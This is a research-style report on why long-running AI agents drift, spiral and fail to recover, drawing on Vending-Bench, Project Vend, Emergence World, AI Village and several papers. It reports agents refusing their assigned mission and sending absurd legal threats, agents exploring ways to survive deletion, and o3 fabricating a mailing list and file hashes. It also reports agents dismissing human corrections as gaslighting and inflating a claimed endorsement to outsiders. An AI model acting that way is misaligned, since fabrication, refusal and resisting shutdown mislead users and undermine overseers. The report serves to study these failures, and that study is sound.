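The variety of DJ GPT's commentary may have protected it from repetition. A commentary about a particular producer and year contains little that fits the next song, so it gives the model less of a pattern to copy. But it could also be that the model was less prone to copying itself in the first place, which made its history more varied. One station per model is too few to tell which explanation is right, and a second GPT station might have developed a catchphrase of its own.

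### How researchers measure drift

Controlled studies of drift began with the narrower problem of chatbots that stop following the character or instructions in their prompt. *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs* (2024) introduced a benchmark that tests whether chatbots maintain prompted behaviour over long dialogues, and included an example of drift in OpenAI's GPT-3.5. According to Lu and colleagues' summary, the chatbots became significantly less faithful to their personas within a few turns.

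When a language model chooses its next word, it gives each earlier piece of text a weight, called attention. The paper reports that the share of attention on the initial prompt falls as the dialogue grows, and hypothesises that this causes the drift. The researchers then increased attention on the prompt with split-softmax, a method that needs no further training. It gave a better trade-off between stability and general performance than two other methods, which supports the hypothesis but doesn't prove it.

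Attention decay could explain how an agent loses a persona, but not what replaces it. The Andon FM prompt gave the DJs the task of developing a voice but did not describe one. If attention to that prompt faded, the DJs would have had little to guide them except their own broadcasts.

Lu and colleagues measured drift inside the model, along the Assistant Axis. Emotional conversations moved the models away from their usual character, and so did requests for writing in a particular voice, such as a rougher and more ironic one. Presenting a radio show with a personality, which a DJ does all day, is largely that kind of writing.

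The researchers also tested whether models behave worse when they are further from their usual character. They had Qwen 3 32B and other models play one of 275 roles in the first turn, then asked a harmful question in the second. The further the first answer was from the Assistant, the more often the second was harmful, with a moderate correlation of 0.39 to 0.52. The role also mattered, because a demon gave more harmful answers than an angel even though both were about equally far from the Assistant. Measuring a DJ's position on this axis could therefore show that it had left its usual character, but not whether it had become an activist or started speaking in jargon.

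A model that has drifted from its usual persona can also return to it. In one conversation, a user told Qwen to play a broker who facilitates insider trading, and it gave out unethical information. After a series of ordinary how-to questions, its position moved back into the normal range, and it refused the next harmful request in half of the repeated attempts. Ordinary tasks seem to correct the drift. Customers give a shop agent many such tasks, whereas the radio DJs spent most of their time writing monologues.

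Lu and colleagues built a more direct correction too. Their method, activation capping, checks the model's position at every token and pushes it back whenever it falls below a set minimum:

new activation = h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0)

Here h is the model's internal activity at one layer, v is the direction of the axis, ⟨h, v⟩ is the current position along it, and τ is the minimum position. If the position is above τ, the last term is zero and h stays the same. On prompts that impose a bad persona, the method cut harmful answers by nearly 60% without lowering the combined score on four tests of ability.

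Nobody has tried capping on a model that runs a radio station. It requires access to the model's internals, which Andon Labs does not have for Claude, Gemini or GPT. The study also used three open models without reasoning, none of which was among the most capable at the time. A capped model might be a worse DJ, since the job calls for a personality and capping keeps the model close to its default one.

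### Does drift level off?

*Drift No More?* (Dongre, Rossi and colleagues, 2025) argues that drift settles at a stable level, rather than each departure from the task making the next one larger. The researchers compared three open models, two from the Llama 3.1 family and one Qwen2, with GPT-4.1 as a reference. At each turn, they gave the tested model and the reference the same conversation and measured the difference between their next-word probabilities using KL divergence, which is zero when the predictions are identical.

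One of their tasks was artificial. The model had to write exactly three bullet points in a formal academic tone, while later messages asked for a more conversational style and personal anecdotes. In the other, the models played customers of a shop or an airline who had a fixed goal. Dongre and colleagues describe the divergence D from one turn to the next as:

D(next turn) = D(this turn) + g + η − δ

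The term g stands for systematic drift, η for random variation and δ for the effect of a correction such as a reminder. If g becomes negative when D is large, it pulls the model back, and D fluctuates around an equilibrium. To find that level, the researchers fitted a straight line to the changes:

change in D = a + b × D

When b is negative, high values of D tend to fall, and the expected change is zero at the equilibrium, D = −a/b. For the smaller Llama model, the equilibrium was 20.4 without reminders and 17.6 when the researchers restated the user's goal at turns 4 and 7. Ratings by another language model also improved with reminders. In some cases, the drift resumed after the reminders.

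The evidence that reminders help is stronger than the evidence for a lasting equilibrium. The conversations ran for only about eight to ten turns, whereas DJ Gemini had been on air for four weeks before its catchphrase appeared. Noise alone can also produce a negative b, because an unusually high reading is usually followed by a lower one even if nothing is pulling the model back.

Using GPT-4.1 as the reference creates another difficulty, because it read both the original goal and the conversation in which the tested model had drifted. If that conversation made both models drift in the same way, the distance between them would stay constant while both moved away from the goal. A fixed standard, such as the number of bullet points, avoids this problem, and Dongre and colleagues checked adherence to such constraints in the artificial task.

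Even if drift levels off, the agent's behavior may stay bad. DJ Gemini's catchphrase spread quickly in January, and its output then barely changed for 84 days, with the template in 99% of it. In the equation's terms, the station had reached an equilibrium, and a drift monitor would have shown a stable reading. Yet Andon Labs called the station "unbearable to listen to", according to The Decoder.

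Reminders may work differently once an agent's persona has drifted, because the model has to interpret a reminder like any other new text. Dongre and colleagues tested reminders by restating a goal that the simulated customer still had. By the time Andon Labs sent DJ Claude encouraging messages, however, it had already come to see its working conditions as unjust, and it interpreted the messages as pressure from management.

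*Agent Drift* (Rath, 2026) reaches the opposite conclusion, that drift accelerates. It reports that drift appears after a median of 73 interactions and reduces task success from 87.3% to 50.6%. These figures come from 847 simulated workflows, and Rath calls them projections. The simulation set both how the agents behaved and which answers were correct, so its results follow from its assumptions. They are not observed rates for working agents, and they are not evidence against the measurements by Dongre and colleagues.

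### Repetition and length

*Measuring What Persists* (Tanner, 2026) describes a case where it would have been a mistake to blame the length of a long-running agent's history for what went wrong. Tanner studied Ada, an agent that worked with him on research over many sessions. A document inserted into every session describes Ada's values and voice and gives example answers.

Tanner asked Ada the same questions many times with different amounts of text in the context window. One test recorded the first word of Ada's answer to a challenge about its identity. With little other text in the window, Ada began with "I" in all 50 attempts. With 155,000 tokens of padding, it began with "This", as the underlying model does without the document. Tanner rated the quality five out of five throughout, so the change in wording would have been an early warning of drift, before a reader could notice it.

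The padding, however, was the same bureaucratic text repeated. Tanner also had a broader measure of how distinct Ada's answers to different questions were, and it had shrunk under this padding. When he used varied text instead, the measure did not change up to 150,000 tokens, so he concluded that the repetition had caused the shrinkage. He has not repeated the first-word test with varied padding, so whether length affects that result is still unknown.

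This result comes from one agent, Ada, which contributed to the research and was measured by its own developer, Tanner. But the result overturned Tanner's own drift experiment, which is a reason to take it seriously, and it fits what happened on the radio. DJ Gemini and DJ Grok filled their histories with near-copies of the same few sentences, while DJ GPT, which ran for just as long, did not. The comparison is imperfect because Ada's repeated text came from outside, while the DJs wrote theirs. A model is more likely to continue its own words than someone else's, so repetition may have been more harmful on the radio than in Tanner's test.

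## Why do agents spiral into stories of emergency, despair or transcendence?

The radio DJs mostly repeated themselves. In other runs the agent also built on its own earlier messages, but each message tended to be more extreme than the last. The agent came to describe a late delivery as a federal crime, and $527 in sales as an achievement beyond all existence.

### A $2 fee and the FBI

The best-documented case is Claude 3.5 Sonnet's shortest Vending-Bench run, which began with the usual error of trying to stock goods before they had arrived. In Backlund and Petersson's published excerpts, the agent was searching the web by message 190 for a chief executive to report a system failure to. Three messages later it wrote to an "Executive Team". The business had no executives or support team, so nobody could tell the agent it was wrong. At message 245 it announced that the business was closing.

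The simulation did not let the agent close the business by email, so the $2 daily fee continued. The agent took the next charge as proof of unauthorised access, and at message 359 it reported an "ongoing automated cyber financial crime" to the FBI. It later listed $24 as stolen and $476 as under attack. These add up to its starting $500, so it had apparently come to count every fee since the first day as theft, including those it paid while it still thought the business was open.

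When the harness prompted it to continue its mission, the agent refused, saying that the business was dead and the FBI had the assets. Twenty messages later it replied with an imitation of a federal crime database, citing the US computer fraud statute. Then it issued a notice about the "fundamental laws of reality", which claimed that the business was physically non-existent and its quantum state had collapsed. At message 471 it announced complete silence. The harness kept prompting it for another 600 messages, and its last reply was empty.

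Each step up to the report to the FBI makes some sense if the previous one was right. A person who had closed a business and still saw money leaving the account would complain too.

Claude 3.5 Haiku believed that a supplier had kept its money and sent nothing, so it wrote to him every day. Its first threats of legal action gave 30 days' notice, but the deadline eventually shrank to one second. The one-second email demanded $30,926.50, made up of a $272.50 refund, $154 for 77 days of fees and $30,500 for the destruction of the business. By day 124, the agent was telling its sub-agent to prepare a "quantum nuclear legal intervention" that went beyond infinity, and the claim had reached $54,520.50. The claim had grown by exactly $502 for each of the 47 days in between, which is the $2 daily fee plus another $500, so the agent seems to have applied the same formula throughout. It could still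 keep a running claim correct to the cent, so it had not lost all its abilities, even though its language had become absurd.

### Despair with money in the bank

Gemini 1.5 Pro also misjudged a delivery, but it wrote no ultimatums in the excerpt that Backlund and Petersson chose. At message 1,729 it said it was down to its last few dollars and hoping for a miracle. It still had roughly $250, about half its starting balance, which would have covered the daily fee for another four months.

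Gemini 2.0 Flash declared its business a failure at message 245. More than 700 messages later it begged for something to do and offered to search for cat videos or write a screenplay about a sentient vending machine. In its next message it asked whether it was only a collection of algorithms in a digital prison.

A later model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, did something similar in the AI Village, where nobody had told it to run a failing business. Its notes were full of reports of broken interfaces, and it published a plea for help online titled "A Desperate Message from a Trapped AI".

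### How one message leads to a more extreme one

A false belief gives the agent a reason to write something dramatic, such as an appeal to executives. That message joins the history and, if nobody corrects it, becomes the most detailed account of the situation in the context window. When the harness prompts the agent again, the most likely continuation takes the emergency for granted, through the same self-conditioning that leads agents to repeat a catchphrase.

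Two features of Vending-Bench probably made the loop harder to leave. The harness's automatic prompt, "Continue on your mission by using your tools", contains no news about the business. The simulated clock also depends on tool use, so while Sonnet refused to act, no new day could begin, and it could not receive the sales reports or delivery notices that might have ended its refusals.

Agents can also spiral when the outside world does reply. In its one-second email, Haiku called the supplier's response deliberately evasive, so the supplier had evidently answered. Haiku had already decided that he was cheating and saw his answer as part of it, much as DJ Claude mistook messages of encouragement for orders.

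The loop explains why an agent keeps acting on a mistaken belief better than it explains why the language escalates. o3-mini received the same prompts in the run where it kept announcing the next day, but its messages stayed calm. In its second-shortest run, Claude 3.5 Sonnet blamed poor sales on the machine's location, when in fact it had not worked out how to stock the machine. It looked into permits and a tax number and arranged meetings about other sites. That run also failed, but it reads like ordinary mismanagement.

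Escalation may depend on the kind of text the agent has started to write. When a demand letter fails, people usually send a sterner one with a shorter deadline, and a model trained on human writing will have learned this pattern. After two or three letters, a person goes to court or gives up. Neither would end the correspondence for the agent, because the harness calls it again whatever it writes, so Haiku could only keep shortening the deadline.

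The same difficulty shows up in the agents' repeated announcements that they have finished. Sonnet wrote "This is my final response" with almost 700 messages still to come. Haiku's one-second email was a "final" notice, and hundreds of messages later Haiku was still telling its sub-agent to prepare the "absolute final ultimate" intervention. An agent that has already used the word "final" needs a stronger one next time, so its language escalates. This is a guess from a handful of excerpts, which Backlund and Petersson presumably chose because they were striking. Nobody has tested whether a harness that let agents stop would prevent the escalation.

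### The night shift of Claudius and Seymour Cash

A spiral can also start from good news. In the second phase of Project Vend, Anthropic moved Claudius to Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5, and gave it a manager, an agent named Seymour Cash that played the chief executive. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week, and Claudius had to report to it in a Slack channel they shared. Anthropic wanted Cash to pressure Claudius to perform, but staff sometimes woke up to find that the two had been writing to each other all night about "eternal transcendence".

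In the published excerpt, Cash and Claudius attach talk of eternity to what is basically a sales report. Cash proclaims an "ultimate final achievement" and says the business went from nothing to $527, plus an infinite pipeline across four continents, in 12 hours and 47 minutes. Claudius repeats the proclamation, calls it the absolute pinnacle and replies with its own "ultimate final confirmation".

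This happened without either agent holding a false belief about a delivery. Each message from one agent prompted a reply from the other, much as the automatic prompt did in Vending-Bench. The two also ran on the same underlying model, and Anthropic says that Cash shared many of Claudius's blind spots. They agreed too readily during business hours as well. Cash approved requests for lenient treatment of customers about eight times as often as it refused them. An independent manager might have pointed out that $527 was a small amount of money. Anthropic eventually got the nightly conversations under control with more forceful prompting.

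Anthropic notes that the conversations might remind readers of a finding from earlier in 2025, published in the system card (the testing report released with a model) for Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. Anthropic had connected two copies of Claude Opus 4 and let them talk after an open-ended prompt, such as one telling them they had complete freedom. In 90% to 100% of the conversations, the copies soon began discussing consciousness and the nature of their own existence. By 30 turns, most conversations had moved on to mutual gratitude, cosmic unity and other spiritual themes, sometimes with Sanskrit, emoji or blank messages. Anthropic called this the "spiritual bliss" attractor and said it had emerged without intentional training.

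The 90% to 100% rate is for philosophical talk about consciousness. A more relevant figure for spiritual bliss comes from automated tests in which the models had a task or a role, where about 13% of interactions reached that state within 50 turns. If two shop agents had the same 13% chance every night, independently of other nights, they would have at least one such night in 62% of weeks (1 − 0.87^7). This is only a rough indication that "sometimes" is about what one would expect, because Claudius and Cash ran on different models from the one in the self-talk experiment and had a different task.

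Anthropic's later automated audits score this kind of behaviour, including unprompted prayers, mantras and spiritual proclamations about the cosmos. A low score in a short audit would be reassuring only about short conversations, and Claudius and Cash had been writing for more than 12 hours when they sent the published messages.

Copies of one model don't always drift into talk of transcendence when they converse. In Emergence World, ten agents on Claude Sonnet 4.6 lived together for 15 days and cast 98% of their 332 votes in favour, Akkil and colleagues report. They agreed about as much as Claudius and Cash did, but they used that agreement to pass laws, including a tax on inaction. They also had to earn credits to stay alive, and they received real news and weather. A town of Gemini 3 Flash agents had the same conditions but still developed what Akkil and colleagues call "shared hallucination",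 elaborate common stories with no basis in the state of the town. Outside information and practical needs may help, but they didn't prevent such stories in every model.

### Why Claude sends lawyers and Gemini despairs

In the published cases, the Claude agents threatened legal action when things went wrong and celebrated when they went well, while the Gemini agents tended towards despair. With so few cases, this difference could be due to chance in which ones were published. However, there is also some experimental evidence that Gemini models tend towards despair.

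*Gemma Needs Help* (2026) tested several families of models for language that resembles emotional distress, using conversations in which the model kept failing or a user kept rejecting its answers. Google's Gemini models and its open Gemma models produced such language much more readily than the others. The paper traced the difference among the open models to the later stages of training by examining versions released from before those stages. In these earlier versions, Gemma was about as prone to distressed language as the open models Qwen and OLMo. Later training made Gemma more prone to it and the other two less.

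Training Gemma on 280 pairs of better and worse answers cut its share of highly frustrated responses from 35% to 0.3%, with no measured loss of ability. If the Gemini agents' despair has a similar origin, a fairly small change in training might have prevented much of it. The link is plausible but indirect, since Gemini 1.5 Pro is an older model and the study's tests were short conversations, not months of running a shop.

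The result is about what models write, and neither it nor the other cases settle whether models feel anything. Training that removes the language of distress might remove an underlying state or only teach the model not to mention it, and there may have been no such state to begin with. The same uncertainty applies to the bliss that Claudius and Cash expressed. A vending agent's expressions of existential dread matter to its operator either way, because the agent isn't stocking the machine while it writes them.

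### The agent that voted for its own deletion

One story of despair comes from the mixed town in Emergence World, where agents on four models lived together. Mira and Flora, two agents on Gemini 3 Flash, had labelled each other as romantic partners, according to SAN's *Researchers put chatbots in a simulation*. Tech Monitor reports that both turned to arson and that one later voted to remove both itself and its partner. In the company's announcement of the experiment, Akkil and colleagues write that Mira cast the decisive vote for its own removal after governance and its relationships broke down. In its diary, Mira called the vote "the only remaining act of agency that preserves coherence".

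Accounts of the case differ on whether the agents invented the removal rule or enacted an existing one. In the company's research paper, Akkil and colleagues explain that a software administrator carries out any proposal that passes with 70% approval, and that its listed powers include removing an existing agent. The power of removal therefore came with the platform, but the agents in the mixed town may have written a law about when to use it, since they added 15 articles to their constitution.

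The platform's instructions also encouraged much of the emotional language. Every agent had a standard prompt stating that it would die if its energy reached zero, and that its ultimate goal was to live, thrive and find fulfilment. Each agent had to end every turn by reporting its mood in two or three words, and could record core beliefs in a store called its "soul". Mira's job was to run social experiments on the other agents. A line about agency and coherence from an agent with these instructions is much less surprising than an appeal to the laws of physics from an agent that sells soft drinks. Vending-Bench is therefore better evidence that such language can appear when the instructions don't encourage it.

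Mira may also have voted for removal as a reasonable penalty rather than out of despair. By the paper's count, Mira and Flora committed 216 of the town's 237 recorded acts of violence, theft and arson, and removing an agent with that record is an obvious use of the town's powers. The diary entry gives some support to the company's interpretation, but the announcement quotes only one phrase from it.

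SAN says that the romantic label linked the two agents' memories and that the agents reinforced each other's negative loops. The paper describes no such automatic link, but it lists a tool for sharing memories with a nearby agent. Each agent's prompt also included its close relationships, with the level of trust and the tone, so Mira would have seen its relationship with Flora in every call. The mixed town's third Gemini agent, Anchor, had violations in 0.6% of its actions, compared with 3.1% for Mira and 7.8% for Flora. This is consistent with Mira and Flora encouraging each other's violations, although Anchor also had a different role and was much less active.

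Emergence, the company that ran the experiment, has a commercial interest in how people interpret the results because it helps small businesses build AI applications (Barkley, 2026, *AI agents lied, stole and voted to 'kill' peers in simulated experiment*). Its announcement calls Mira's vote a milestone and concludes that future autonomous systems need formally verified safety architectures, meaning software limits that developers can prove will hold. The research paper also argues for such limits but does not discuss the vote. The company ran each town several times but published figures from one representative run, and it did not say whether any agent voted for its own removal in the others.

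In the company's second experiment, released in September 2026, agents did nearly the opposite. Barkley reports that they explored ways to survive deletion when they believed humans might shut the experiment down, and that they also voted to "kill" another agent. The researchers had introduced phishing attacks and misinformation this time, so the two experiments are not directly comparable, but together they give little reason to think that such agents consistently want to be deleted or to survive.

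## How do agents recover from a breakdown?

Agents that broke down in Vending-Bench rarely recovered, but Backlund and Petersson report that some eventually went back to selling drinks. They published excerpts from one such run, by Gemini 2.0 Flash.

### The email that Gemini read twice

In this run, Gemini declared its business a failure at message 245 and later begged for something to do. By message 1,002 it was writing about itself in the third person, as "the agent". In its story, the agent was staring into a digital void when a new email arrived. The agent assumed the email was another shipping notice for products it couldn't reach, but it had nothing to lose, so it checked its inbox.

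At message 1,081, the agent in the story reread an email and noticed that it was dated after the agent's failed attempt to stock the machine, so the goods must have arrived after that attempt. Gemini then told its sub-agent to restock. This worked, and Gemini made some sales.

Gemini took 836 messages, about two fifths of the maximum run, to go from declaring failure to noticing the date. Nobody helped it during that time, and the harness only repeated a reminder to continue.

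The switch to storytelling may have helped Gemini recover. While it answered every reminder by saying that it could not go on, there was little in its history to prompt it to write anything else. A story needs a next event, and an email is an obvious one for an agent that runs a business. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's closure notices and crime reports were meant to end the matter, so they did not call for a next event. But this is one run, and Gemini might have reread the email without the story.

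### What ended each breakdown

Claudius recovered by inventing a prank to explain why it had thought it was human. Unlike Gemini, which had corrected its false belief, Claudius replaced one with another. Both agents could do their jobs again, but Claudius's recovery was less secure because its notes now recorded that someone had altered its beliefs. It could have used the same explanation the next time a customer contradicted it.

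The known ways out of a breakdown differ in what triggers them and in how much help the agent gets:

| Trigger | Example | Outside help |
|---|---|---|
| New evidence from the environment | Gemini 2.0 Flash notices the date of an email | None |
| A story that permits a return | Claudius decides that it was the victim of an April Fool's prank | Employees disputed its claims, but nobody suggested a prank |
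| Human correction | A person corrects the AI Village's agents about o3's list of 93 contacts | Yes |
| Removal of the bad text from the context window | Tested in experiments | Yes, unless the text drops out through age |
| Reset to an empty history | Tested in experiments | Yes |
| Model swap | DJ Gemini's template apparently ends when Andon Labs replaces the model | Yes |

Only Gemini's recovery was clearly spontaneous. Claudius's was partly spontaneous, because it came up with the prank explanation itself, but only after several people had told it that it was not a person.

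An agent could also recover without help if the harness removed old text from the context window, including the text that stated the false belief. Claude 3.5 Sonnet did not recover this way because it kept writing new refusals, so the window always contained recent ones.

### How often agents recover

Backlund and Petersson don't count the recoveries, and none of the field experiments reports a rate. The benchmark's sales figures give a rough idea of how often agents stopped for good. Every model stopped selling, on average, before its run ended, Claude 3.5 Haiku after 13% of the simulated days and Claude 3.5 Sonnet after 82%. These averages include agents that simply neglected the shop. The limit of 2,000 messages also hides late recoveries. If Gemini had given up at message 1,300 and taken as long to notice the date, the run would have ended before it did.

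Recovery from small errors in short tasks is much better documented. *When to Intervene?* (Duan, Jia and colleagues, 2026) examined 1,259 runs in which agents used websites and desktop programs. It identified 1,403 errors, such as typing a departure city into the browser's address bar, and found that agents fixed 725 of them (52%) without help. The median recovery took two steps in desktop tasks and three in web tasks, but the longest took 78.

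Vending-Bench agents probably also fixed most of their small errors quickly, but their breakdowns started with the errors they did not fix. A recovery rate of 52% for ordinary errors is therefore weak evidence about whether an agent can recover from a breakdown, such as the one in which an agent wrote to the FBI.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the model behind Claudius, recovered from 45.6% of its errors on desktop tasks, compared with 65.9% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The gap was about the same on tasks where both models made errors. In *ReflectPO* (2026), the small open model Qwen3-8B recovered from only 18.7% of its faulty steps, and it corrected every error in 14.2% of the runs that contained any.

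In Duan and colleagues' data, fixing only some of the errors hardly helped. Agents completed 60.0% of tasks when they recovered from every error, 18.0% when they recovered from some and 20.6% when they recovered from none. Easy tasks may explain part of the 60.0% figure, because an agent is more likely both to fix its errors and to finish when the task is easy.

Agents also recovered from 76.0% of later errors when they had already recovered from one of the same type, compared with 47.5% when the earlier error was of a different type. Duan and colleagues think the agents were reusing what they had learned. But some types of error are easier to fix, and an agent that has fixed one of those will probably fix another of the same type too.

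### Planted errors and reasoning models

Researchers can study recovery more directly by planting errors in a model's history. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025), researchers gave a model a list of words, each paired with a number. On every turn, the model received a word and had to add its number to a running total. The researchers replaced the model's earlier answers with a history in which they controlled the share of wrong answers.

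The more errors the history contained, the more mistakes the model made on turn 100. Very large models were nearly perfect after an error-free history, but they still got worse as the share of errors rose. However, Qwen3 models with reasoning turned on stayed just as accurate even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues noticed that these models did not refer back to their earlier answers when they reasoned, which may be why the errors had no effect.

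This shows that reasoning can stop a model from copying its mistakes, but not that it repairs them. A turn counted as correct if the model added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong. A shop agent that did the same would record each day's sales accurately but add them to a wrong bank balance.

Reasoning protects a model less when it has to read the faulty work. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 reasoning models on problems after showing them one or two incorrect solutions and telling them to check each one first. Most open models lost around 10 to 20 percentage points on competition mathematics. With one incorrect solution, GPT-OSS-20B was the worst affected, losing between 27 and 38 points on each of four contests, while GPT-5 lost at most about 6.

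Telling the models that the solution was wrong did not restore their accuracy. In a number puzzle, their new answers still resembled the wrong one in structure. GPT-OSS-20B got worse with each round of revising its own work. *Pigeonholing* (2026) found a similar pattern in seven open models answering science questions. More than 75% of their wrong answers repeated a mistake already in the context.

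Nobody has compared reasoning and non-reasoning models on recovery from a breakdown that lasted days. Letta's *Introducing Recovery-Bench* (2025) provides the closest evidence. It started agents from the point where a weaker model, GPT-4o mini, had failed a command-line task. Claude 4 Sonnet scored highest on fresh tasks (34.8%) but came third at recovery, where GPT-5 ranked first despite scoring only 20.2% on fresh tasks. OpenAI's reasoning model o4-mini scored lowest on fresh tasks but recovered much better than GPT-4.1, which does not reason before answering. This suggests that reasoning helps recovery, although these models differ in many other ways.

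A more accurate model can correct a smaller share of its own errors. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey, describes a comparison in which GPT-3.5 answered 66% of questions correctly and fixed 26.8% of its errors unaided. The strongest model answered 94% correctly but fixed only 16.7% of its errors. Its few errors were probably harder to notice.

The survey also concludes that models do not reliably correct their reasoning without outside information. According to *Where Did We Go Wrong?* (2026), they can often correct it when someone shows them where the error is. The date on Gemini's email did roughly that by pointing to the attempt to restock.

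### Arguing with the agent or clearing its history

An operator who finds an agent in a breakdown can argue with it, delete the misleading text or show it evidence. *Reset Is Not Recovery* (Shnaidman, 2026) compared these remedies in short conversations where a simulated user repeatedly insisted on a wrong answer to a multiple-choice question and then stopped. The study tested seven small open models on two sets of 500 questions each, giving 14 combinations of model and question set. A remedy counted as successful if the model's answers returned almost exactly to what they would have been without the pressure.

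| Remedy | Successes out of 14 |
|---|---|
| Asking the model to ignore the earlier pressure | 2 |
| The user admits that the claim was wrong | 2 |
| A stronger instruction at system level | 2 |
| Asking the model to check its answer | 3 |
| Replacing the conversation with a neutral summary | 11 |
| Replacing it with a restatement of the facts | 12 |
| Deleting the pressure from the history | 14 |

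Deleting the pressure was almost certain to work here, because it left the model with nearly the same text as if the pressure had never happened. The results with summaries are more informative, since a working agent usually needs some of its history. Partial deletion helped less. In the five worst-affected combinations, the extra probability that models gave to the wrong answer fell from 0.46 to 0.28 when Shnaidman removed the more forceful messages. It fell to almost zero only when all of the pressure was removed.

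Giving the model evidence worked well even when the full conversation was kept. Accuracy averaged 37% after a request to ignore the pressure and 93% when the model also received trusted information based on the correct answer. An operator rarely has the correct answer, but for a vending agent a current stock list would come close to one. The agent also has to accept the evidence, and Claude 3.5 Haiku did not accept its supplier's replies.

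Clearing the history does not always help. *Networked Synthetic Social Engineering on the Web* (2026) gave agents a misleading history and then a correction. Agents that kept the dialogue made 62 correct decisions out of 120, and those with a fresh context made 57. The difference was not statistically significant after adjustment for multiple tests, but it gives no reason to expect clearing to help.

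An agent's mistakes also have effects outside its history. If the operator had deleted Haiku's threats from the context window, the supplier would still have had them in his inbox.

*Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error* (Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues, 2026) tested what happens when an agent's history no longer matches the world. The agents filled in plans, such as a week of meals, by looking up values and entering them. The researchers took 319 points at which an agent had entered a wrong value, restored each one exactly and had GPT-5.5 or Claude Sonnet 5 continue from there.

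With the original history, the models got 50% of the next few open entries right. When the researchers rewrote the history so that the agent appeared to have entered the correct value, but the plan still held the wrong one, the score fell to 44%. When the researchers left the error visible and added a note with the correct value, the models scored 66%, compared with 51% for a note of the same length without useful content.

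The rewritten history contained the right answer, so a model that copied what it saw should have done better with it. The models may not have returned to an entry that looked finished, but that would explain only part of the loss. More of it came from other entries, and Pakhomov and colleagues do not know why. Many of the continuations also ran out of steps, which may have affected the size of the differences.

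Their second experiment changed the message that an agent received after trying to update a database. Models completed more tasks when the message was accurate. When the update had not taken effect, they completed 45% of tasks after a message reporting failure and 28% after one reporting success. When it had taken effect, they completed 38% after a failure message and 49% after a success message.

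Letta's results seem to favour clearing an agent's history. Its agents did best when they saw only the state of the computer after the failed attempt, worse when they also saw a summary of the previous agent's actions, and worst when they saw that agent's full history. But Letta left the history out, whereas Pakhomov and colleagues replaced part of it with a false one. An agent with a false history may see no need to inspect the computer, as an agent without a history must. Letta also sells software that manages agents' memory, so it benefits from the conclusion that histories need managing.

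*AgentRewind* (Zhuang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) returns the agent's history and environment to the same earlier point so that they still match, while keeping information from the failed attempt. This improved completion of long engineering tasks. A shop agent could use the method to restore its price list, but not to undo an email it has sent or a delivery it has paid for.

### Recoveries that only look complete

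An agent's return to normal work is weak evidence that it has corrected its beliefs. When a customer asks Claudius the price of a drink, Claudius has no reason to say whether it is human. To find out what it believes, someone would have to ask it later, preferably in a conversation that did not mention the earlier episode.

Published recoveries are also a poor sample, because researchers tend to publish the dramatic ones. Backlund and Petersson chose to print the run in which Gemini wrote a story about itself. An agent that made the same mistake about a delivery, checked its stock the next morning and carried on would have recovered much better, but its run would have been less interesting to publish. The same bias affects failures, so the published cases can't show whether recoveries or permanent breakdowns are under-reported.

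The false belief may also survive in the agent's notes after it disappears from the conversation. Claudius's record of the meeting with security could have misled it weeks later, when nothing else in its context window mentioned that night. Anthropic does not say whether anyone deleted the record.

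## How do an agent's own notes carry errors forward?

A false note in the AI Village took up the agents' working time for days. Claudius also made a false record of a meeting with security, but nobody has reported that it caused any trouble later.

### The list of 93 people

In the weeks before their story event in San Francisco, the agents in AI Village needed people to invite. o3 told Claude Sonnet 3.7 to look up a nonexistent mailing list of 93 people. According to AI Village, Sonnet took this as an instruction to create the list and made an empty file called "RESONANCE-Mailing-List-Export-93", after the story's title. An agent that later found the file could conclude that the list had existed and its contents had been lost.

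All four agents searched for the contacts for four days. o3 reported SHA-256 hashes for files that weren't there, according to AI Digest's *Write a story and celebrate it with 100 people in person*, a timeline that Claude Sonnet 4.5 summarised and that may contain errors. A SHA-256 hash is a 64-character code that a program computes from a file's contents so that people can check the file is intact. Unless o3 computed the hashes from other files, it must have made them up.

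The agents kept searching for the list even after several people told them it had never existed. Claude Opus 4 tried to rebuild it from its mailbox and ended up with the addresses of the agents and the helpdesk. Sonnet's version also had three venue contacts, and o3 eventually added some media outlets.

Adam, one of the organisers, later told the agents he thought one of them had hallucinated and all of them had then recorded the hallucination to memory. His message was about sign-up responses the agents believed they had lost. This was probably a variant of the same belief, since the timeline quotes his message in its account of the list. Three days later, Opus opened the sign-up form and found eight real responses.

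AI Village estimates that every agent lost more than eight hours to the list. The agents worked two hours a day at the time, so this was more than four days of work.

### Why a false note is worse than a passing error

A chatbot's mistake usually ends with the conversation. In the Village, an agent has to update its memory file after every 40 actions, Asterisk explains, and the harness puts that file into the prompt at the start of the next session. When the file gets too long, the agent summarises it. A false claim can become harder to correct at each stage of this cycle:

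1. It loses its source. When o3 mentioned the list in the chat, the others could see who had made the claim and ask where the list came from. A line in a memory file stating that the list exists gives them nobody to ask.
2. It returns as established fact. The agent reads it at the start of every later session.
3. New notes cite it. An agent that has spent a day looking for the list records the search, and that record later looks like evidence that there was something to find.
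4. It outlives the text that could refute it. The chat in which o3 first mentioned the list leaves the context window, so an agent can no longer see that o3 never produced it.

This gets worse when several agents share a false note. Four memory files that mention the same list look like four independent sources, even though they all trace back to one message from o3.

Asterisk describes an incident, possibly the same one, in which agents spent a day searching for an invented document and then took the human correction for gaslighting. Their logs proved only that they had searched. An agent running on Claude Opus 4.5 later claimed in a history of the Village that the agents "chose to trust their collective experience over official pronouncements".

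An agent can also leave a correction out of its notes. During the Village's sabotage game, the agents voted out an agent called Claude Code after it had a technical failure. An administrator confirmed the next day that the failure was real. The agents acknowledged this but let their vote stand, and one of them recorded that Claude Code had been "falsely claiming platform issues". Anyone who relied on that note would not have known that the administrator had confirmed the failure.

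Some false notes lead to more exaggerated claims over time. The agents recorded that all future outreach should mention Heifer International's supposed approval of their benefits tool. By the end of the campaign, they were telling people that Heifer's teams used the tool to check more than 100 million potential beneficiaries. The memory entry explains why the agents kept repeating the endorsement, but they must have added the number later.

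### Context poisoning in Pokémon

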